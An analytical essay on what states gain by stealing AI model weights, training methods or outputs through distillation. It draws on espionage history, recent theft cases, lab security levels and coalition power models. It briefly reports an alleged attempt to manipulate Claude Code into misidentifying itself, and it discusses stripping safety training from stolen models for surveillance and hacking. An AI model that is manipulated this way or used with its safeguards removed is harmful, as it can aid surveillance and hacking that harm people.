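Of these, only weights give the thief all of the model's capabilities at once. They may even give the thief more than the public can buy, because developers hold back their strongest systems. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents internal figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where Kaplan is chief science officer. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists the scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index. An unreleased model from November 2026 scored 186.3, against 179.4 for the strongest released model. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, released in June and August, were 4.7 points apart, so at that pace the unreleased model was about three months ahead of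 the strongest released one.

A thief can train a stolen model further, and Kaplan's figures give some idea of how much this can add. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, yet they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the index. The difference came mostly from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. But according to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of practice environments for this, and a thief who has only the weights doesn't have them.

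Algorithmic secrets matter more the faster methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach a given capability with a sixth of the training compute needed a year earlier. Epoch AI explains that the method places models on a common capability scale and uses training compute data to separate improvement due to more compute from improvement due to better software. Kaplan goes further and writes that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years.

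If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result sixfold a year, a six-month lead in methods is equivalent to having about 2.4 times as much compute. A thief with a seventh of the victim's compute and methods six months out of date therefore trains with the equivalent of about an eighteenth of the victim's compute. Stealing the victim's methods raises that to a seventh but no higher, since the victim still uses them too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold if both sides benefit equally from a trick. Some methods help the larger party more, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which gives bigger savings at larger scale.

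According to Kaplan's essay, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia ran at 40% of its peak, it could complete 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks, or in three to eleven weeks across Cottier and Bye's range. A thief who had the methods and the data could therefore train such a model at one large Chinese data centre.

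*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, treats the disclosure as bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring large stocks of compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so the largest ones could have used more. That seems a fair correction, but the worry remains. Getting to the point where a single run works is the expensive part, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

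Developers evidently think their secrets are worth protecting. Anthropic gave METR, an outside evaluator, unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, requires no break-in but gives the thief less than a stolen copy would. Epoch AI compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 62.1%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 33.8%. From several such comparisons, Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute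 needed by a factor of several, but probably less than ten, and says the evidence is patchy. Distilled models also tend to do worse outside the tests their developers had in mind, and they still need reinforcement learning of their own.

A victim can limit distillation by keeping its best model for internal use or selling access only to chosen customers, but these measures don't work against someone who already has the weights. Distillation therefore brings the thief closer to matching only the models the victim has released, and only after their release.

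### How a stolen snapshot ages

Whatever weights are worth on the day of the theft, they are worth less later, because the victim keeps improving its models. One way to measure how quickly is the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. After t months the frontier's lead over a snapshot from today is then

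lead = 2^(t / 3.6)

The table combines this with the compute shares. It assumes that the thief adds nothing to the stolen model and that the compute ratio stays at 7.2. It also assumes that the time horizon can stand in for A, which is a much less safe assumption.

| Months after the theft | Frontier's lead over the snapshot | Thief's AI power relative to the victim's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 14% |
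| 3 | 1.8 | 8% |
| 6 | 3.2 | 4% |
| 12 | 10 | 1.4% |

If the thief's own laboratories are L months behind the victim's and improve as fast, they will match the stolen model after L months. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, so a Chinese thief that only ran the stolen model would have a better model than its own for six to nine months, after which the advantage would be gone. Stealing an unreleased model would extend that period by however many months the model is ahead of public ones. A state with no AI industry would keep the benefit until open-weight models caught up.

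The time horizon is only a rough stand-in for power. A model that can handle ten-hour tasks isn't ten times as useful to an army as one that can handle one-hour tasks. It might be barely more useful, or it might be able to do something the weaker model couldn't do at all. METR's tasks are also largely about software, and a 50% success rate is too low for many military jobs. By the efficiency estimate from Ho and colleagues, a snapshot falls behind more slowly. The compute needed to match it falls by a factor of 2.4 in six months and 6 in a year.

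A stolen model's age also matters more for some uses than for others. A model that can break into a water utility's ageing control system can still do so a year later if nobody has repaired the system. But if defenders use the newest models to find and fix flaws, a year-old model may quickly become useless for attacking them. A state that wants to sort intercepted phone calls can keep using an old model for a long time.

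The whole calculation also assumes a single theft. A thief who can return for every new model avoids the decay altogether.

### Why anyone would steal weights

People who study AI lab security disagree about why a thief would want the weights. Selling access looks like a poor motive. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia couldn't compete with OpenAI on price because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. Banerjee imagines other governments paying $100 million or more for a stolen copy, but doubts that it would be worth much to them if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. In the formula, A − a is small for the buyers, and k is small for most of them too.

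Running the model in secret makes more sense. The thief can remove the safety training and use the model for surveillance, weapons development or hacking. The developer's own service might refuse to help with these tasks, or the developer might notice who was asking. A government might value this even if the stolen model were no better than its own, although it could also remove the safety training from an open-weight model without stealing anything.

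Banerjee thinks a thief mostly couldn't learn how to build the next model from the weights, since weights reveal a model's architecture but little about how its developer trained it. An exception would be a model trained on the company's internal documents, because the thief could ask it about them. A reader of the post doubted that current models are trained on such documents, but thought the weights might reveal more about the architecture and even the training data than Banerjee allowed. The disagreement may matter less than it seems, because Banerjee also notes that an intruder who can reach the weights has probably taken many of the company's secrets as well.

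A thief could also use a stolen model to speed up its own research. Banerjee gives the example of an internal model that makes its developer's research five times faster, and thinks stealing such a model would make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to leap ahead. Faster research is probably the most serious reason for a rival with a large AI industry to steal weights, and it would make an unreleased model a better target than a released one.

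Using AI researchers to speed up research takes compute, both to run them and to carry out their experiments. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab would still do research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart if both had the same model. The thief would start level with the victim but fall behind again unless it had more compute for research than the victim, or the victim slowed down.

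Parrack calls the American lead in models "functionally illusory" if China can close most of the gap overnight by theft or distillation, and recommends using some of that lead to improve security. This is compatible with AI Futures Project's view that a thief can steal everything and remain behind. Theft or distillation can easily erase the months of lead in model quality, but not the lead in compute. Anthropic describes compute as "the most important ingredient" for developing frontier models, though it supports export controls on chips and so has an interest in making this point.

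### Can a thief absorb what it steals?

Scholars of military technology have long debated a similar question, which is how much latecomers gain by copying what others have paid to invent. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue that the advantage many scholars assumed latecomers have is now much smaller, because weapons have grown so complex since the late nineteenth century that an imitator can no longer learn enough from a design. The missing knowledge is in engineers' experience and firms' routines, which spies can't easily steal. They contrast imperial Germany, which kept up with British battleship design before the First World War, with China, which has had difficulty matching American stealth fighters despite extensive cyber espionage.

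Stolen weights are a hard case for this argument because they are the finished product. On suitable chips, the copy performs exactly as the original does, and the thief doesn't have to understand why. Someone who steals plans for a jet engine still has to build the engine, and that is where imitators fail.

The argument applies much better to the chips. Making the most advanced ones requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, a Dutch company, has built. Another country with a full set of ASML's blueprints still could not produce the machines within a year. Gilli and Gilli help explain why K is so hard to copy, as the product formula assumes.

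Algorithmic secrets are somewhere in the middle. A written description of a training method may leave out dozens of small choices that make it work, and Epoch AI points out that a developer who understood a rival's innovation on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. Yet AI researchers have absorbed one another's ideas far faster than aircraft makers have. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other labs had their own within months. They didn't need to steal anything, which suggests a competent thief with the actual code would not take long.

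AI may lower the barrier further. A stolen model that is good at programming can help the thief's staff adapt it to unfamiliar chips and carry out methods they only half understand. No technology could give this kind of help when Gilli and Gilli wrote. A fighter jet, for example, can't help the engineers who are trying to copy it.

Their article drew replies in the same journal later in 2019 from Shahryar Pasandideh and Michael Horowitz. Horowitz had identified a different obstacle in an earlier book, *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), which argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how far an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Copying the technology solves neither problem. An intelligence agency could probably put a stolen model to work within weeks, because its analysts already sit at computers and read text. An army that wanted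 to use the same model to plan operations would have to change how its officers give orders and decide whose judgement to trust. By then, the model could easily be a year old.

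## What has been copied so far

As of early December 2026, no government or leading AI company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, the kind of theft that would matter most in a balance-of-power model.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. The victim may not have noticed, and a government that does find out may have reasons to keep quiet. American intelligence learned from decrypted Soviet cables that Ted Hall, a young physicist on the Manhattan Project, had passed atomic secrets to Moscow. The government did not prosecute him, partly because doing so would have revealed that it could read the cables. The public learned of his spying only in 1995.

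The White House memo that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, released in April 2026 concerns distillation, which doesn't give anyone the weights. Some news reports still give the impression that the models have already been stolen. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), which draws on the memo, describes foreign actors cracking into American networks to extract frontier models.

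The public record includes a great deal of alleged distillation, a few insiders who took secrets or allegedly tried to, and Cold War cases old enough for scholars to estimate what the thieves gained. In these cases the victims kept what the thieves copied, and thieves who gained anything usually needed months or years to do so. The cases therefore don't fit the occasional description of AI theft as an instant transfer of power.

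### Six companies and millions of exchanges

The fullest official account of distillation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026. The agencies allege that six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write) from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

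| Company | Period | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since late 2024 | Extracted reasoning and specialist abilities to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Improved its models' programming and customer-service skills |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Extracted reasoning and programming abilities for its M2 model |
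| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Improved Step 4's programming and its handling of multi-step tasks |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Extracted billions of tokens, including from GPT-5.5 |

American developers don't offer their models in China, so the companies allegedly reached them through "transfer stations", a grey market of resellers that hide where a request comes from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

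This kind of theft is unusual because the thief is often a paying customer. The American developers kept their models and collected some subscription fees, so they may have come out ahead at first. They lose revenue later if cheaper models trained on their outputs take their customers.

It is much harder to tell how much the Chinese companies gained. The agencies say that distillation brings "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower training costs, but they don't quantify either saving in their summary. They also call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This shows how badly the companies wanted the data, but working out how good their models would have been without it would require a comparison with similar models trained on other data. Probably only the companies could do that.

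Parts of the advisory are also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, while GPT-5 came out that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek kept updating its models, so later versions could have drawn on both, but the original R1 could not. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and use. This is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details, but it doesn't mean that the campaigns didn't happen.

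The agencies also call DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had already said in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, so it was a poor guide to the cost of developing such a model, with or without distillation.

According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said in February 2026 that they had been victims of distillation. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to three Chinese labs. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to distill R1 into smaller models, including the Qwen2.5 versions that Epoch AI compared, so the three labs had enough material to teach a model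 a good deal. However, some of the 16 million exchanges may have had nothing to do with training, since MiniMax also used Claude Code for everyday programming.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a developer needs by a factor of several, but probably less than ten, which gives a rough idea of what the data was worth. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a threefold saving equals about seven months of progress in methods, and a ninefold saving about fifteen. Either would be a big help to a company short of chips.

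Two claims reported from the Kratsios memo seem to conflict. The Washington Examiner reports that Kratsios said copiers can't reproduce the full capabilities of American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the resulting models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. Both can be true if distilled models do well on popular tests but worse elsewhere, as Epoch AI has found they tend to. In that case, a government that judges its rivals by their models' test scores will overestimate how much power they have gained by copying.

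Distillation can be quick. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and by September the agencies were accusing Moonshot of having used it to train Kimi K3. If they are right, Moonshot collected its data within about three months. But a company that distils has to gather the outputs, train on them and test the result, then repeat the process when a better model appears.

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the American complaints a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* (2026). Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, credited that progress to China's self-reliance and strength in science, and called for more cooperation. Neither statement addresses the specific claims about accounts and models. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies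 warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and that China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. Martindale also notes that developers may be able to stop direct querying fairly easily, but that it is harder to stop a company from buying records of other people's conversations with a model.

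In the advisory, the agencies say that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but not that it ordered them or received the results. A balance-of-power model therefore needs a reason to count Alibaba's abilities as China's. One reason is that a government can probably get a domestic company to help it when it wants to. But several of the six companies also publish their models' weights, so anyone, including American firms, can use whatever those companies copied. Bystanders, who only fall behind under the simple copying rule, then gain something as well.

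### An engineer with 14,000 pages

Linwei Ding's case is the best-documented theft of AI secrets. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on its data centres. From May 2022 to the spring of 2023, he copied material from Google's internal documents into a notes app, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the prosecution's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. More than 2,000 of those pages contained trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

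The trade secrets described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They did not include model weights. A rival that learned to connect its chips as well as Google does would get more performance from each one. Such secrets therefore raise the value of the thief's compute more than the quality of its models.

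In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. A senior FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Economic espionage requires an intention to benefit a foreign government, or knowledge that the theft will do so, and in August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of that charge because the evidence was insufficient. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's view that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

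The seven theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports a sentence of one day less than a year in prison and more than $189,000 in restitution. Each count carried up to ten years. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the United States imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities tied to Ding.

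There is little sign that any rival gained capability. According to The Wire China, a magazine that covered the trial, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the secrets to anyone, or even opened the notes after uploading them. He did try to profit from what he knew. In November 2023, while still employed by Google, he offered investors onstage in Beijing a version of Google's computing platform for China to "replicate and upgrade". His company, Zhisuan, had two full-time employees and one part-time employee. FBI agents broke down his door in California about six weeks after the pitch.

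The Wire China's account also suggests that the documents would have been hard to use. An interviewer at one Chinese company worried that Google's engineers might not adapt well to working elsewhere, because its systems were so integrated and largely built in-house. Sinovation Ventures, a Chinese investment firm, turned down an earlier pitch that Ding had worked on because it left too many technical points unexplained. Both reactions fit Gilli and Gilli's argument that much of what makes a complex technology work is in people's experience and firms' routines. Ding had that experience, and when a Chinese business partner asked about confidentiality, he replied that it covered the documents but not what an engineer knows after leaving the job. A state that wants a rival's methods may do better to hire its engineers, which is often legal, than to ask them for files.

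Ding's files produced no visible gain, but that is weak evidence of what a state could do with the same material. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria's ruling that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Courts mostly see the thieves who get caught, and a competent intelligence service would not tell investors what it had stolen.

A more recent case involves spoken secrets. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI found an encrypted audio recorder behind a television in an executive meeting room on 30 September 2026. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, a Saudi national, on a charge of trying to intercept conversations. OpenAI has no indication that he or she took weights, source code or customer data, and the criminal complaint includes no explanation of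 what the recordings were for. The trial will start on 20 January, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026). If the allegation is true, somebody thought executives' conversations were worth a serious risk. Such conversations can reveal information that a copy of the weights wouldn't contain, such as which research directions a company has abandoned.

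### How much time the atomic spies saved

Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project is the best example of a theft whose results are known. The spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, fewer than Ding uploaded. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded on 29 August 1949, copied the American plutonium implosion design. The United States still had its bombs, factories and scientists, but it no longer had a monopoly on nuclear weapons.

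David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is among the most thorough histories of the Soviet programme, thought espionage had saved the Soviet Union roughly two to three years. Soviet physicists were world-class and would have built a bomb anyway. Their first test, in 1949, came four years after the first American one, and without espionage the gap would have been six or seven years. Espionage therefore cut the delay by between a third and a little over two-fifths.

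Michael Gordin is more sceptical in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009). Soviet scientists checked the stolen data repeatedly, partly because they feared it was disinformation and partly because they had reason to think they would be killed if a test failed. Gordin thinks it an open question whether they saved any time, though they certainly removed a lot of uncertainty. Holloway's figure is also a judgement, and no experiment could settle the matter. Still, checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, so it seems likely that they saved some time.

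Stolen weights would need much less checking than stolen atomic designs, because a thief can see what a model can do by running it, although tests might miss a deliberately hidden flaw. Dan Wang puts China's lag at six to nine months. If theft cut that lag by the same proportion as in the atomic case, it would save roughly two to four months. Finished weights could save more, because the thief wouldn't have to build anything from a design.

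Soviet atomic espionage also partly undid the control of materials, which complicates the idea that scarce physical resources limit what a thief can do with a copy. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's high-quality uranium ore. The simplest bomb design uses enriched uranium, which the Soviet Union could have produced from its poorer ore only slowly and at great expense. But that ore was good enough to make plutonium, and the stolen design showed how to build a plutonium bomb. Algorithmic secrets could similarly weaken export controls on chips if they let a state reach the same result with less compute or worse hardware.

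A few years can matter a great deal. In 1948 Stalin refused Kim Il Sung's request to support an invasion of South Korea, but in 1950 he agreed. Historians think he did so partly because he believed Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the United States from intervening. The Soviet arsenal was then tiny compared with the American one, so a government that measured only the Soviet Union's gain in power would have missed its greater willingness to take risks.

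### What East German spies were worth

Economists have better measurements of a less dramatic case, East Germany's industrial espionage. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson (2020) used the East German foreign intelligence service's records of the information its informants sent home between 1970 and 1989. They matched this information to industries and tested whether East Germany caught up with West Germany faster in the industries where its spies had delivered more.

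Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the average productivity gap between East and West Germany at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without East German espionage. They measure total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. East Germany may have sent its spies to the industries it was already trying hardest to improve, and these might have caught up anyway. The result holds up when Glitz and Meyersson account for several other channels through which technology could have reached the East, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it.

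By this estimate, two decades of systematic espionage measurably helped East Germany's economy as a whole, but the country remained far behind. A relatively small number of high-quality reports produced most of the benefit, so the volume of stolen material is a poor guide to its value. The same caution applies to the page count in Ding's case and the token count in Moonshot's.

The gains were also larger in industries that were already close to the West German level. This fits poorly with the product formula, in which whoever is furthest behind gains the most for a given amount of compute. East German factories had to understand a stolen process before they could use it, and the more advanced factories were better at understanding it. Stolen weights can be used without that understanding, but algorithmic secrets seem closer to the East German case, which suggests that a strong Chinese lab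 would gain more from them than a country with no AI industry.

### How well labs guard their weights

Whether a state could take weights quickly depends on how well their owners protect them. The standard reference is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute. It identified 38 ways of attacking a developer and set out five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. The first level should stop amateurs, and the fifth should stop the most capable states even when they make a particular theft a top priority. Nevo and colleagues thought that no developer could reach the fifth level at the time, and that getting there would take new research and help from national-security agencies.

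That assessment is more than two years old, and developers have tightened their security since. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its most capable models, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Such limits help because weights are very large files. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte. A fast connection could move that much data in a few hours, while a restricted one might need weeks. Compression can shorten the time. Anthropic designed these protections mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers, and a state that targets one company can spend far more than they can on getting in.

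Security in practice looked weaker in the Google and OpenAI cases, though neither involved weights. Ding uploaded his first batch of 129 files in a single day in May 2022, and Google didn't confront him until December 2023. Even then, an investigator accepted his signed statement that he had deleted everything and closed the case. Google discovered the rest only after someone tipped it off about his presentation in Beijing. At OpenAI, the executive meeting room had no security camera when the recorder was installed, and the engineer had been near the room almost a dozen times that month without permission to use it. OpenAI says it found the device within days of its installation and used its AI models to help trace it.

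Outside hackers are also increasingly targeting AI models and source code, according to a September 2026 report by Google's threat-intelligence group, cited by CNN. The number who have succeeded is not public. Ding needed only ordinary employee access to copy files for about a year. In 2026, a leading developer could release several new models in that time.

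## Which coalitions can still block after a theft

Once a thief has had the months it needs to put a stolen model to work, the new division of power determines which states can still protect themselves. The biggest changes may happen to states that had nothing to do with the theft.

Four small examples with invented numbers show the range of outcomes. In each, a thief copies something from a victim, and any other states are bystanders. As before, the results about copying follow from Niou and Ordeshook's definitions but do not appear in their work. A state can block an attack by forming a counter-coalition or by winning over one of the attackers. By their first theorem, no state faces elimination as long as every state is essential.

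| Case | Power before | Minimal winning coalitions before | Power after | Minimal winning coalitions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Theft restores blocking | 60, 25, 15 | Victim alone | 60, 60, 15 | Victim and thief; victim and bystander; thief and bystander |
| (b) Theft exposes a bystander | 40, 22, 21, 17 | Victim with any one other state; the other three together | 40, 40, 21, 17 | Victim and thief; victim and larger bystander; thief and larger bystander |
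| (c) Thief overtakes victim | 90, 50, 20 | Victim alone | 90, 150, 20 | Thief alone |
| (d) Thief has too little compute | 210, 20, 10 | Victim alone | 210, 60, 10 | Victim alone |

Each list of powers gives the victim first, then the thief, then the bystanders.

### A theft that saves a bystander

In case (a), the victim starts with 60 of the 100 units, so it is predominant. The other two states have 40 between them and can't stop it even together. The thief then copies 35 units of capability and draws level with the victim. The total is now 135, and any two states together have more than half of it (67.5) but no state does alone, so all three are essential.

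The bystander still has 15 units, but its share of the total has fallen from 15% to 11%. Its prospects have improved anyway, because an alliance with the thief, which would have been 10 units short of half before the theft, would now be 7.5 units over half. Copying always weakens a coalition made up only of bystanders, but a bystander that can ally with the thief may end up much better off.

This works even if the thief doesn't match the victim. After copying 20 units, the thief would have 45, and the victim's 60 would be exactly half of the new total of 120. The thief and the bystander could then block the victim but not beat it, and by the second theorem the division would stop changing. If the thief copies more than 20 units, all three states are below half.

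The bystander may still have to give up resources to survive. If the victim and the thief hold 60 units each and the bystander holds 15, the victim and the thief could threaten to split the bystander's units, which would leave each of them with exactly half of the total. Under the rules of the 1986 model, the bystander could respond by ceding 7.5 units to one of them and would keep the other 7.5.

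Scholars disagree about how safe a world of three powers is. Wagner found that three is the most stable number, but *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* argues that three-power systems are more warlike than systems with two great powers or with many. Its evidence comes from the kingdoms that followed Alexander's empire in the third century BC, China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD, and the last decades of China's Northern and Southern Dynasties in the sixth. Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "stable". Wagner means that every state survives, and states can fight often without destroying one another. But both Chinese cases ended with one state ruling the whole country, which is harder to reconcile with Wagner's result.

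The same article finds that the two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest. In case (a) they could have done so before the theft, but their alliance would have been too weak. The article also finds that when one of the three suddenly declines, the other two race to prey on it. It is unclear whether a victim whose weights were copied has declined in this sense. Its share has dropped from 60% to 44%, but it can still field everything it could before, so it is a much less tempting target than a state that has just lost a war.

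### What is missing with only two states

Many discussions of AI rivalry cover only the United States and China. To see what this leaves out, we can give the bystander's 15 units in case (a) to the thief, so that the victim is predominant with 60 units to the thief's 40. If the thief then copies 20 units, each has 60, half of the total, and neither can overcome the other.

If the thief copies only 19 units, the victim still has 60 against 59 for the thief and bystander together, so it remains predominant. With two states, a theft does not end the victim's predominance until the thief has closed the whole gap. In case (a), the thief had to close only 20 units of a 35-unit gap because the bystander supplied the other 15.

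Parity between two states is also fragile, because any further gain by either one makes it predominant. At 60, 60 and 15, the bystander's 15 units let either stronger state gain up to 15 more, by copying or growth, before it holds more than half the total.

Two-state models can't show a coalition blocking an attack. A state can resist only if it is strong enough alone, and it can't offer the attacker's ally a better deal because the attacker has no ally. These models also can't show a theft helping or harming any other state.

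### A theft that exposes a bystander

Case (b) has four states, with 40, 22, 21 and 17 units. Half the total is 50. The victim, the strongest state, can win with any one partner, and the other three can win against it if they all join, so every state, including the smallest, is needed in at least one winning coalition.

The thief copies 18 units and now has 40, the same as the victim. This raises the total to 118 and half the total to 59. The smaller bystander still has 17 units but is now inessential.

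Before the theft, two coalitions needed the smaller bystander to win, but its support no longer decides the outcome for either. Its coalition with the victim still has 57 units, but that has gone from 7 more than half the total to 2 less, because the thief's gain raised the total. Its coalition with the thief and the larger bystander has grown from 60 units to 78, but those two now have a majority without it, with 61.

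Before the theft, the smaller bystander could also have secured its safety by ceding 10 of its 17 units to the victim, which would have brought the victim to exactly half the total. After the theft, the total is 118 and half is 59, so ceding all 17 units would bring either of the strongest states only to 57. The other states have also lost a reason to protect the smaller bystander. When half the total was 50, absorbing it would have given the victim 57 units and made it predominant. Now the same conquest would leave the victim short of half and would not threaten the remaining states.

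The larger bystander has only four more units, but the theft improves its position. Before the theft, it needed either the victim or two other partners to win. Now it can win with either the victim or the thief, so both have reason to seek its support.

Conquest of the same size would not have had this effect. Suppose the thief and the two bystanders, with 60 units against the victim's 40, had joined forces and the thief had taken 18 units from the victim. The victim would then have 22 units, the thief 40, and the bystanders 21 and 17, with the total still at 100. The victim and the thief would have changed places. The thief could win with any one partner, the other three could win together, and all four states would be essential. The strongest state and the smaller bystander would still have 57 units together, which would still be enough to win.

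The smaller bystander would also have been safe after a smaller theft, because it becomes inessential only if the thief copies more than 14 units. At 14, the thief and the larger bystander have 57 of 114 units, exactly half, so they still need the smaller bystander for a majority. After the full theft, the smaller bystander would be safe again if it received a copy worth four units, because it would then be level with the larger bystander.

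### When the two strongest states are level

The result in case (b) may look like an accident of the numbers, but a simple argument shows that it is general. Suppose a theft leaves the two strongest states with v units each, and the remaining states have S units altogether, less than 2v. Half the total is then

v + S/2

A coalition with both strong states always wins, and a coalition with neither always loses. If the strong states are on opposite sides, each side gets v units from one of them, so the smaller states decide the outcome. The winning coalition is the one whose smaller members hold more than S/2, half of the smaller states' total resources.

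If there is only one smaller state, as in case (a), it always breaks the tie, however weak it is. If there are two, the stronger one holds more than S/2 and can break the tie alone, so neither of the two strongest states needs the weaker one. In any four-state system, a theft that makes the two strongest states equal therefore leaves the weakest inessential, unless it is exactly as strong as the third. For example, if the third state had 21 units, the weakest would be inessential whether it had 17 units or 20.

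Three smaller states often avoid this danger, because all three are essential as long as none outweighs the other two combined. In the earlier five-country example, if country B copied enough to match A at 120 units, the others would have 50, 40 and 40. Neither A nor B could win with only one of them as a partner, but either could win with any two, so even the smallest could still bargain over their support.

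Small states should therefore worry more about how they compare with one another than about how far they trail the leaders. When two great powers are equally strong, a state that is one of many similar middling powers is fairly safe. If one middling power becomes much stronger than the rest, both great powers need only that one, and the others lose their value as allies.

### Why matching can't create a new predominant state

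In cases (a) and (b), the thief ends up exactly as strong as its victim. Such a theft can make a bystander inessential, but it can never create a new predominant state.

Suppose that after the theft the victim holds v units and the thief holds t units, with t no greater than v. The new total is at least v + t, and therefore at least 2t, so the thief holds at most half of it. The victim and the bystanders have what they had before, while the total has risen, so any of them that held half or less before the theft now holds less than half. So no state that wasn't predominant before the theft can be predominant after it.

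If the thief matches the victim exactly, the victim also holds at most half of the total resources, for the same reason, so a predominant victim always loses that status. A predominant bystander may keep it, since two small states can copy from each other without reducing a much larger state's share to half.

The proof also implies that case (b) needs at least four states. With three, a state is inessential only if another is predominant, and a matching theft, in which the thief only catches up with its victim, can't make any state predominant. Such a theft can therefore make the third state safer but can't expose it.

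The proof doesn't cover a thief that ends up stronger than its victim because it has more chips to run the stolen model on.

### When the thief has more compute

Case (c) uses the product formula, in which power is model quality times compute. The victim has 30 units of compute, the thief 50 and the bystander 20. The victim's model has quality 3 and the others have quality 1, so their powers are 90, 50 and 20. The victim is predominant with less than a third of the compute. Once the thief runs the stolen model, its power rises to 150 out of a total of 260, and the thief is predominant instead.

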